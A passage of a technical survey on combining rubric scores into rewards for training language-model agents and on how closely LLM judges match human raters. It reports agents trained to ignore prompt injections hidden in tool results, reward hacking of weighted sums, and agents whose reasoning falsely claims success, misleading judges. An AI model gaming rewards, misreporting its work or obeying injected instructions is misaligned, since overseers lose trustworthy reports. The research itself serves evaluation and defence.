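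The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the grading rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more independent evidence, because multiple-choice questions have known answers. The researchers found that fixed weighted sums gave more control but could be brittle.

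The importance labels themselves made little difference. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, the trained model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the labels. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, perhaps because the language model that wrote them was poor at anticipating real mistakes. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. At least in this experiment, having a broad list of criteria mattered more than weighting them well.

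*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a cleaner comparison because it changed only the aggregation and kept the wording of every criterion. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, then used a language model to score its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' consensus criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

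| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training with the weighted sum made the model's answers cover more of the checklist but made them much less appropriate. The other two rules did better on both measures, although under all three the answers were well below the untrained model's in appropriateness. Answer length wasn't the main cause of the drop, since a version with answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 for appropriateness. The result also depends on the field, as the two alternative rules recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness on science questions.

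Two groups of researchers have found that a judge's overall rating can be a better reward than a weighted sum. The case for using an overall rating is weaker for agents, because a single rating doesn't show whether honesty fell while courtesy rose, and it gives developers no separate score to base a veto on.

### Vetoes, minimums and constraints

A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed weight, however hard it is to meet, which makes the easy ones attractive. Before training any model, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited 300 medical answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more checklist item, without any analysis, raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. In the shop example, courtesy is the easy criterion, and B's politeness partly offsets the cancelled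 order in the total score.

A veto stops this by setting the whole reward to zero if the agent fails a chosen criterion. A milder rule, which some developers call conditioning, withholds only the credit for an easier criterion. A minimum makes the lowest score the reward. With courtesy on a scale from 0 to 1, the four attempts get these advantages:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +1.36 | +0.39 | −1.36 | −0.39 |
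| Courtesy counts only if there are no side effects | +1.62 | −0.83 | −0.83 | +0.04 |
| Veto on side effects | +1.14 | −1.59 | +0.02 | +0.42 |
| Vetoes on side effects and on dishonesty | +1.28 | −0.98 | −0.98 | +0.68 |
| Minimum of the four scores | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The veto on side effects correctly lowers B's reward from 2.9 to 0. But it also raises the advantage of C, which lied, from −1.36 to slightly above zero. C's advantage rises, even though its reward hasn't changed, because B's lower reward pulls the group's average down to just below C's. A second veto, on dishonesty, fixes this, but then B and C get the same advantage even though B at least made the refund.

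The minimum also gives C and D the same score, so an agent that has failed gains nothing by admitting it. Any rule that requires both success and honesty has the same problem. It therefore seems better to leave success out of the veto and give it ordinary credit.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a formula for this effect. Suppose an agent gets credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them, and it meets each criterion i independently with probability pᵢ. A small increase in pᵢ then raises the expected reward in proportion to the product of the other probabilities. If the agent is harmless in 90% of attempts and succeeds in 50%, going from never honest to always honest adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the group's weight to its expected reward. If it succeeds in only 5% of attempts, the same change adds 4.5%.

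Strict rules also produce more groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. If the agent succeeds cleanly and honestly in 5% of its attempts, 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain no such success. In the medical experiments, putting all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group gave identical rewards in about two-thirds of the training groups. Even so, appropriateness was as good as with several smaller groups of criteria (36.9 against 36.8), and coverage was only a little lower (33.5 against 35.0). Partial credit within each group of criteria did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the improvement over the weighted sum doesn't seem to depend on a strict veto.

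Judge errors are another problem with requiring every criterion to pass. If there are ten criteria and the judge gets each one right 95% of the time, a perfect trajectory passes only about 60% of the time. Under a weighted sum, one wrong verdict lowers the reward by a tenth.

A large weight can do much of what a veto does. The shop's other three criteria add up to at most 3, so if harmlessness has a weight above 3, any harmless attempt will score higher than any harmful one. Harmful attempts still differ in reward, which preserves some training signal. However, the large gap between harmless and harmful attempts accounts for most of the group's standard deviation, so GRPO shrinks all the other differences.

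However, modest changes in weight may have little or no effect. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Brevity was easier to learn, and the model learned it first, at the expense of correctness. Halving the weight on brevity barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect.

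Giving the model the brevity reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GRPO, this raised its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50.2% to 53.3%. It also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 2.1% to 29.2%, which was still below the 85.6% before training.

A constraint limits how often something may happen. For instance, the shop might want to maximize the reward for success, honesty and courtesy, provided that at most 1% of attempts cause damage. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains models this way. The reward becomes R − λh, where R is the reward without the harmlessness score and h is 1 if the attempt caused harm and 0 otherwise. The training code raises λ while harm is more frequent than the limit and lowers it once harm is rarer. The four attempts have R values of 2.4, 2.9, 1.0 and 1.5, so B starts in first place. By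 the time λ reaches 2, B's reward has dropped to 0.9, the lowest of the four. Developers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance, but they must accept a small rate of harm, and a judge that misses harm will keep λ too low.

### Normalising each criterion separately

The shop could also avoid choosing scales by hand. Liu and colleagues propose a method called GDPO, which normalises each criterion before adding them up:

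1. Normalise the scores on each criterion j in the same way as GRPO normalises the total reward: Aᵢⱼ = (rᵢⱼ − mⱼ) / σⱼ, where mⱼ and σⱼ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that criterion.
2. Add the results, with weights if desired: Aᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ Aᵢⱼ.
3. Normalise these sums again over the whole training batch, which contains many tasks, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add criteria.

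With equal weights, step 2 gives the four attempts +0.98, +0.63, −0.98 and −0.63, whether courtesy runs from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 1. This is much better than the raw sum, but B does better than it did when courtesy was only rescaled. Every criterion now has the same spread within the group, so courtesy counts as much as success. A gains 1 for succeeding and loses 1.18 for being curt. If the shop cares less about courtesy, it still has to give it a lower weight. A weight of 0.25 changes the advantages to +1.86, +0.04, −1.86 and −0.04.

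Liu and colleagues designed GDPO mainly to prevent a loss of information. Imagine two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards. If one attempt earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the other attempt earns both rewards, GRPO still gives −1 and +1, although the gap is twice as large. GDPO gives −2 and +2 in that case. (The paper's own figures are smaller by a constant factor because it calculates the standard deviation slightly differently.)

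Another of the paper's examples is wrong. Three attempts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so their totals are equal and GRPO gives them all zero advantage. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. With equal weights it doesn't, because the second reward is one minus the first and their normalised values cancel out. GDPO can separate equal totals if the weights differ or if there are more than two rewards. But it isn't obvious that it should, because if developers really value two criteria equally, attempts with the same total deserve the same advantage.

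The measured gains over GRPO are mostly modest. The tool-calling figures below are averages over five training runs.

| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling over several turns, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
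| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Answers over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On AIME, GDPO mainly reduced the accuracy lost to the length reward. Combining GDPO with the conditioned length reward brought the 7B model to 57.7%, above its untrained level. On programming problems with three rewards, the GDPO and GRPO models passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO model wrote fewer buggy and overlong answers. Both methods nearly always failed on the multi-turn tasks, which resemble agent trajectories most closely.

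Liu and colleagues also tried skipping the division by the standard deviation, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. The tool-calling model then never produced the correct format. The correctness score ranged from −3 to 3 and the format score only from 0 to 1, so a scale problem like the shop's may have contributed. This result doesn't show that Moonshot's rule is generally bad.

All of these rewards came from fixed rules, which give the same output the same score every time. Judge scores are noisier, and GDPO can amplify the noise. Plain GRPO magnifies tiny differences only when the attempts' total rewards are nearly equal, but GDPO does so on every criterion where the attempts have nearly equal scores.

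*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) normalises scores against fixed reference statistics instead, so a small difference stays small even when all the answers in a group are alike. It also adjusts the weights during training, giving more to weak areas and risky answers and less to criteria that duplicate one another. Changing weights are harder to audit because the same answer can receive different rewards at different points in training.

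GDPO has had some success with model-judged scores. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) used it to train image-captioning models with scores for correctness, coverage and language quality, and reported better results than with GRPO. Its 3B model gained 5.0 points on a test of how useful captions are for answering questions, and 30.2 on a test that compares captions directly. An earlier training method had gained 12.6 points on the usefulness test but lost 16.6 on the direct comparison. The two methods differ in their rewards as well as their normalisation, so the better balance can't be attributed to GDPO alone.

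### Rewards that rise and fall together

Plain GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, and this depends on how the criteria relate to one another. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from a standard identity for the variance of a sum:

Var(R) = Σⱼ Σₖ Cov(rⱼ, rₖ), where Cov(rⱼ, rₖ) = σⱼ σₖ ρⱼₖ

Here ρⱼₖ is the correlation between two rewards. If the rewards tend to rise together, the variance is larger and GRPO's advantages are smaller. If one tends to fall when the other rises, the advantages are larger. The researchers consider this a useful way to adjust the size of training updates, but object that rewards with larger numerical scales dominate the adjustment. In their example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance only because its values are larger, even though it correlates little with the others.

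Their method, CorrGRPO, therefore replaces the covariances with correlations:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / √(Σⱼ Σₖ ρⱼₖ)

CorrGRPO has the same numerator as GRPO, so it never turns a positive advantage into a negative one. It only changes how strongly each group of attempts affects training. In the shop example, the correlations add up to about 0.68 and the denominator is 0.82. With courtesy scored from 0 to 10, A's advantage is then −2.43 instead of −1, so training penalizes the clean success even more. Developers still need to put the scores on sensible scales first.

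In a coding experiment with seven rewards, the 7B model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of held-out LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. On the average of four coding benchmarks, CorrGRPO beat GRPO at all four model sizes, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at 7B and was within 0.2 points of it at the other sizes. This is a useful outside test of GDPO, although the developers of a competing method ran it.

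The experiment on agent security is more relevant to trajectories. The agents had to complete a user's task over several tool calls while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the tool results. They got one point for completing the task and one for not carrying out the attacker's instructions, and programs checked both. The figures below combine the two scores, so they are high only if an agent both resists attacks and completes its tasks.

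| Model | AgentDojo, GRPO | AgentDojo, CorrGRPO | Agent Security Bench, GRPO | Agent Security Bench, CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1% | 89.6% | 14.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 86.0% | 31.4% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.3% | 79.6% | 57.4% | 58.6% |

The agents trained on AgentDojo tasks, so Agent Security Bench is the better test of whether the gains carry over. The gains do carry over, but their size varies a lot. The 3B model improved greatly on AgentDojo because it completed more tasks, even though attacks on it succeeded slightly more often, in 1.5% of cases instead of none. On a third benchmark, InjecAgent, attacks succeeded less often against all three models. Against the 7B model, they succeeded in 6.2% of cases instead of 13.5%.

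These results don't show that the correlations themselves are responsible, because CorrGRPO also changes the overall size of the updates, which can itself affect training. The experiments also didn't use a judge. Two of a judge's scores may be correlated because it confuses the criteria, in which case the correlation is weak evidence about the agent's behaviour.

### Credit for single utterances

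All of these rules still give every part of a trajectory the same advantage. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, divide the reward among an agent's individual utterances. They work in SOTOPIA, the simulated social world described earlier, and train Qwen2.5-7B as follows:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters and produces complete conversations.
2. A judge reads each finished conversation and rates, from 0 to 1, how much each utterance contributed to the outcome on a given criterion. The utterance's reward is rₜ = G × aₜ, where G is the episode's score on that criterion and aₜ is the rating.
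3. For each criterion, the code rescales these rewards to run from 0 to 1. It then averages three criteria: goal completion, relationship and knowledge.
4. A separate reward model learns to predict this average from the conversation up to that point, without seeing what comes later.
5. The policy first imitates GPT-4o's conversations. It then trains with GRPO on single utterances, using the reward model's predictions as the reward.

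Step 3 rescales each reward by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the gap between the highest and the lowest. The formula doesn't specify which utterances this covers. If it covers only one conversation, G cancels out, and a helpful remark in a failed negotiation gets the same reward as one in a successful negotiation. The outcome affects the reward only if the lowest and highest values come from many conversations.

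Yu and colleagues compared several ways of assigning credit on 14 difficult scenarios. GPT-4o scored goal completion from 0 to 10, and the partner in each conversation was the model trained only to imitate GPT-4o.

| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, only imitation | 6.76 |
| The full episode score for every utterance | 5.61 |
| The full episode score for one utterance, nothing for the rest | 6.64 |
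| Shares of the episode score that add up to 1 | 6.74 |
| A separate rating for each utterance, goal only | 7.21 |
| A separate rating for each utterance, relationship only | 7.24 |
| A separate rating for each utterance, knowledge only | 6.93 |
| A separate rating for each utterance, all three criteria | 7.81 |

Giving every utterance the full episode score produced a worse model than imitation alone. When the judge rated utterances without seeing the rest of the conversation, the goal score fell from 7.81 to 6.69. The rest of the conversation may show that a seemingly pointless remark won the other person's trust. The exact weights on the three criteria made little difference.

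Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score as much as rewarding the goal did. Friendlier agents may reach their goals more often, or GPT-4o may give a friendly agent more credit for the same result, and these scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 on the difficult scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself in the same role. On the full set of 90 scenarios it scored 8.31, slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 8.19 but behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.42.

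To rule out reward hacking, Yu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five different models as evaluators and five as partners. The improvement held up throughout, and they concluded that the model hadn't exploited its evaluator. This is reasonable evidence against a trick that works only on GPT-4o, but other language models may well share its tastes. The human ratings are more informative:

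| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Utterance rewards, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Utterance rewards, all three criteria | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters confirmed the gain over the earlier method. But adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised the scores GPT-4o gave by 0.60 and those human raters gave by only 0.09, so the human raters did not see most of the apparent benefit of combining criteria.

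The combined reward also has no criterion for honesty. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help an agent in a negotiation, and this reward can credit such a claim for advancing the goal. SOTOPIA has criteria for keeping secrets and obeying social rules, but the final reward omits them.

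## Agreement between judges and human raters

Yu and colleagues needed human scores of the same conversations to discover that GPT-4o's scores exaggerated the benefit of combining criteria. Comparison with human ratings is the main test of a judge. Researchers have people label a set of trajectories, run the judge on the same set and measure how closely its ratings match the human labels. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested judges this way on trajectories from agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers.

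### The measures

Suppose a person and a judge each check 200 of the shop's refund attempts, once for success and once for harm to other orders.

| Criterion | Both answer yes | Only the judge answers yes | Only the person answers yes | Both answer no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Harm | 4 | 16 | 6 | 174 |

- **Accuracy** is the share of attempts on which they agree: 170/200 = 85% for success and 178/200 = 89% for harm.
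- **Precision** is the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that the person confirms: 80/100 = 80% and 4/20 = 20%.
- **Recall** is the share of the person's "yes" verdicts that the judge also finds: 80/90 = 89% and 4/10 = 40%.
- **Cohen's kappa** corrects accuracy for luck: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). Here pₒ is the accuracy and pₑ is the agreement that would result if both gave out their "yes" verdicts at random. For success, the judge answers yes to 50% of attempts and the person to 45%, so pₑ = 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.5 and κ = 0.70. For harm, pₑ is 0.86 and κ is only 0.21.
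- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, subtracted from 1. It also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales, where it can count a 1 against a 5 as worse than a 4 against a 5. In this example it comes to 0.70 and 0.21, the same as kappa.
- **Correlation** suits graded scores but ignores constant differences. A judge that gives every message two points more than a person does still has a correlation of 1.

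The judge is more accurate on harm than on success, yet it missed six of the ten harmful attempts, and 16 of the 20 attempts it flagged were harmless. Its accuracy is high because it and the human raters agreed that 174 attempts were harmless. A judge that never reported harm would be 95% accurate, but its recall and kappa would be zero. Precision and recall are therefore much more informative than accuracy for rare faults.

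These figures need to be compared with how often human raters agree with each other. If two experts agree on 89% of trajectories, a judge that agrees with one of them on 89% is about as consistent as a second expert. The same figure would be poor for a criterion on which experts agree 99% of the time. In many studies, raters settle disagreements by discussion, which makes the final labels more reliable than any one rater's. A judge can therefore match those labels more often than two raters match each other without being better than a careful human rater.

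### AgentRewardBench

The most detailed early study comes from Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks came from five web benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to updating schedules in IT management software. Six experts on web agents examined the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and answered three yes-or-no questions about each trajectory:

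- success: did the actions achieve the goal?
- side effects: did the agent perform "unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects"?
- repetition: did the agent loop through actions that made no progress?

A second expert relabelled the GPT-4o agent's attempts at WebArena tasks and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases, which provides a human baseline for success labels only.

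Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the trajectories, using two existing designs, AER and NNetNav, and a simplified one of their own. AER reads the agent's reasoning and actions along with the final screen. NNetNav reads summaries of how the page changed after each step and gives a rating from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success. The simplified judge reads the actions, the reasoning and the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements), and answers all the questions in one response. The table compares some of the judges with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks.

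| Evaluator | Precision on success | Recall on success |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Simplified judge, GPT-4o, tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Simplified judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| AER, GPT-4o, captioned screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Simplified judge, Qwen2.5-VL, tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Simplified judge, GPT-4o mini, tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |

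No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the trajectories each judge accepted had failed. Lù and colleagues concluded that judges need higher precision to be useful for filtering training data or for reinforcement learning.

The rule-based checks had the opposite fault and missed 44% of the successes. One WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave the right answer in a full sentence failed. Rules did much better on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, with 100% precision and 91.9% recall.

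Both rule-based evaluation and language-model judges could rank agents wrongly. On WebArena, human experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its attempts and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The success rates were 25.6% and 29.5% under the rules, and 50.0% and 52.6% according to the GPT-4o judge, so both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher.

Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed. The published recall figures imply that only about 27% of the test trajectories were successful, and that the GPT-4o judge accepted about 13% of the failures and had an accuracy of about 86%. If half the trajectories had been successful, the same error rates would have given the judge a precision of 86% instead of 70%. This affects comparisons with later studies, whose agents succeed more often.

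### The same judge on three criteria

The judges' agreement with human raters varied far more across criteria than it did between judges on success. Lù and colleagues examined GPT-4o mini most closely and varied the information it received about the final page. Each cell in this table gives precision, then recall.

| Final page shown as | Success | Side effects | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and screenshot | 62.1%, 81.7% | 6.5%, 31.9% | 92.5%, 16.8% |
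| Tree only | 61.5%, 86.1% | 7.2%, 70.8% | 78.6%, 46.4% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5%, 78.3% | 6.6%, 31.9% | 92.3%, 18.5% |
| Neither | 60.7%, 73.9% | 7.2%, 76.4% | 78.1%, 59.1% |

The precision on side effects is close to chance. The recall figures imply that the experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 trajectories, or 6.5%, so a judge that flagged trajectories at random would also have a precision of about 6.5%. With only the screenshot, GPT-4o mini flagged 32% of the trajectories that had side effects and about 31% of those that didn't.

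Larger models did somewhat better. GPT-4o found 92% of the side effects when it had the tree, but only by flagging about 77% of all trajectories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 14% precision and 44% recall when it had the screenshot. If the shop used GPT-4o's verdicts to deduct points for side effects, it would penalise about 12 harmless attempts for every harmful one. An agent trained on this reward would learn to avoid whatever GPT-4o flags, which might just be extra steps.

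The wording of the question may explain part of this. Almost any unnecessary click "could" lead to a side effect, so a judge that takes the question literally will usually answer yes. The experts evidently read it more narrowly. A criterion about actual changes, such as "the agent altered an order other than the duplicate", might work much better, but the study didn't test other wordings.

About 53% of trajectories contained repetition, and GPT-4o mini was usually right when it reported a loop. But it missed most loops when it had the tree, the screenshot or both, though not when it had neither. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 94% to 97% of the loops, with a precision of 79% to 83%. Every judge that answered the question about side effects had poor precision on it.

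Showing GPT-4o mini the screenshot, with or without the tree, also made it much less likely to report either kind of fault. Lù and colleagues suspect that extra information distracts the judge. A change to the judge's input that barely affects verdicts on success can halve the recall on another criterion, so developers need to check each criterion again after every such change.

### How the judges went wrong

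Lù and colleagues also read cases in which a GPT-4o judge was wrong. They describe four patterns of error but don't say how common each is.

- **The agent misreads the screen.** A user asked for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. The judge accepted this.
- **The agent's reasoning is misleading.** After several failed attempts to apply a search filter, an agent wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the task as a success.
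- **The judge misses a detail of the instruction.** A user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it and put it in the cart but never bought it. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.
- **The judge misunderstands an action.** An agent found the travel time that the user had asked for, then reported the task as infeasible instead of giving the answer. The judge noticed that the travel time was on the screen and overlooked the wrong final action.

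In the first two patterns, the judge accepts the agent's own account, a bias that the next section covers. The cereal case is different because the judge had the correct instruction and a record showing no purchase. Splitting the task into "found the right cereal" and "completed the purchase" would at least have made the judge check for the purchase.

### Phone agents

The models in that study are now old. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested newer judges on 931 trajectories from four phone agents, covering 289 tasks and 68 Android apps. Two to four raters, from a group of nine graduate students, labelled each trajectory. The labelling form also had questions about side effects and repetition, but the researchers tested the judges only on success. Pairs of raters agreed on success in 88.4% of cases, and the raters settled the rest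 by discussion. The researchers combined six judge designs with five models, and the resulting 30 judges were between 76.4% and 90.9% accurate.

The best phone judge used Gemini 3 Flash and a simple prompt with up to 48 screenshots. Its precision was 87.6% and its recall 96.3%. The web judges' precision was 70%, but precision rises with the share of successes, and 53% of the phone trajectories were successes, about twice the share in the web study. Recall clearly improved, but the phone judge accepted about 15% of the failures, slightly more than the 13% that GPT-4o accepted in 2025. The comparison is rough because the tasks and agents differ, and obvious failures are easier to reject.

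More elaborate judges weren't reliably more accurate than the simple prompt, which had the highest accuracy with three of the five models and was within 1.2 points of the best design with the other two. Of the inputs that the researchers varied, the number of screenshots mattered most. With GPT-5-mini, three screenshots at full resolution gave 87.1% accuracy, and 16 at a quarter of the resolution gave 91.2%. With 192 screenshots, which had to be shrunk much further to keep the cost the same, accuracy fell to 86.6%.

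The same experiments provide evidence on the disputed question of whether judges should see the agent's chain of thought. With three screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points, or by 3.2 points when it also had a text description of the screen. Adding the reasoning did not change Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy. Developers who withhold the reasoning to avoid training the agent to disguise it therefore seem to lose little accuracy in judging whether the agent succeeded.

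*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on separate criteria as well as on overall success. It uses a simulated iPhone with 26 apps that hold one fictional user's messages, bookings and payments. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, read each full trajectory and graded overall success and each rubric item, with an average of 8.4 items per task. Four people graded 128 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.6. The judge agreed with them on 89% of the success verdicts (κ = 0.77) and 86% of the 1,094 rubric items (κ = 0.69). Each trajectory seems to have had only one human grader, because the numbers of trajectories the four people graded add up to 128. The study gives no figure for agreement between people.

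Kappa is lower for rubric items than for overall success mostly because errors are more frequent on the items. Jang and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which rises when most items have the same answer, and about 67% of the items were satisfied. But chance agreement is about 56% for the items and 53% for overall success, and that three-point difference accounts for only about a quarter of the gap.

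On the same trajectories, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human raters slightly more than GPT-5.4 Mini did (κ = 0.79), while the full GPT-5.4 agreed least (κ = 0.51). The full GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 27 trajectories and wrongly accepted only one. A more capable model can thus match human raters less closely, in this case because it applied a stricter standard. It may not be a worse reward, though, since false acceptances may do more damage in training than false rejections.

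A version of the judge that examined each step separately agreed with people less (κ = 0.51 on the rubric items) than the judge that read the whole trajectory, and it produced 188 false acceptances compared with 79. It counted an item as satisfied if any single step seemed to satisfy it. This rule may be the problem, rather than step-by-step scoring itself, because one mistaken "yes" in up to 50 steps is enough for an item to be accepted.

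*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the simulated iPhone, reports the highest agreement. Its 130 tasks leave out details that the agent must infer from the user's history or ask about. For example, "book me my usual restaurant" leaves open the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. On 100 trajectories, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with people on 95.7% of the criteria (κ = 0.89) and 97.0% of the verdicts on overall success (κ = 0.94). A separate judge checked whether the agents' questions to the user covered what the agent needed to ask (κ = 0.90) and whether they were necessary (κ = 0.82).

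These kappas are well above those in iOSWorld, even though the apps are the same. One likely reason is that the judge received the user's profile and the hidden details of the task. To check the booking, it only had to compare the restaurant, time and party size with known values. The judge was also a newer model, and experts had checked every rubric by running the tasks. The study doesn't separate these causes. The 97.0% agreement reflects three disagreements in 100 trajectories, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%.

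### Desktop agents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used much finer labels in *OSWORLD-PRO*. They broke 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent must complete in order. At every step of the trajectories, annotators recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. The work took more than 5,000 hours and produced over 67,000 labels. A reviewer labelled each trajectory independently before discussing it with the annotator, so agreement between humans can serve as a baseline for every criterion.

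The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models tested and Luna is the smallest. Both ran at their maximum reasoning effort.

| Criterion | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 0.987 |
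| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 | 0.847 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 | 0.869 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 0.940 |

Sol nearly matched a second person on targets and completion, but it was 30 points behind on feasibility and 19 on progress. Each row counts only steps for which the judge got the previous rows right, which probably inflates the later scores. Without this condition, Sol was still close on completion, giving the correct final status for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second person.

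Luna was nearly as good as Sol on completion and cost $15 for the whole set, compared with $250 for Sol. On progress, it was 22 points worse. A developer who needs a cheap judge for training could therefore reward completed subgoals with some confidence, but should be much more wary of rewarding progress at each step.

The longer Sol reasoned, the more often it wrongly judged that the agent could have achieved a subgoal. People marked 15.3% of the subgoals as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort.

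### Observable and evaluative criteria

Across these studies, judges agree best with human raters when a criterion describes something that either appears in the record or doesn't. A completed subgoal usually leaves a trace such as a saved file or a confirmation message, and a loop appears as repeated actions. SOTOPIA's judge loosely fits this pattern, since it matched people well on goals and badly on secrets.

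Feasibility and side effects require the judge to reason about things outside the record. It can't decide whether a menu option exists without considering menus the agent never opened, or whether an action was unnecessary without working out what the user would have wanted and what else the agent could have done. Criteria about the absence of a fault also require the judge to check every action. A single confirmation can establish that a refund went through, but not that the agent harmed no other order.

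For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility and progress are more subjective than the other criteria. If an agent adds a feature that contains a bug, for instance, people could reasonably disagree about whether it made progress. But people disagreed only slightly more on these two criteria. On feasibility, a second person scored 91.6 and the best judge scored 67.5, so subjectivity explains only a small part of the judge's shortfall.

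The rubric items in iOSWorld show a weaker trend. This table lists the main item types and how often the judge and the human grader disagreed on each.

| What the item asks about | Items | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping, selecting or clicking | 27 | 0.0% |
| Opening an app | 270 | 11.5% |
| Sending, submitting or confirming | 127 | 11.8% |
| Identifying or verifying something | 158 | 13.9% |
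| Reporting or answering | 166 | 15.1% |
| Other questions of meaning | 289 | 15.6% |

Jang and colleagues call the judge perfectly reliable on simple actions such as taps. It made no errors on 27 items, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. The judge also erred on 11.5% of the items about opening an app, even though that action is easy to observe. Making a criterion concrete helps, but it doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts.

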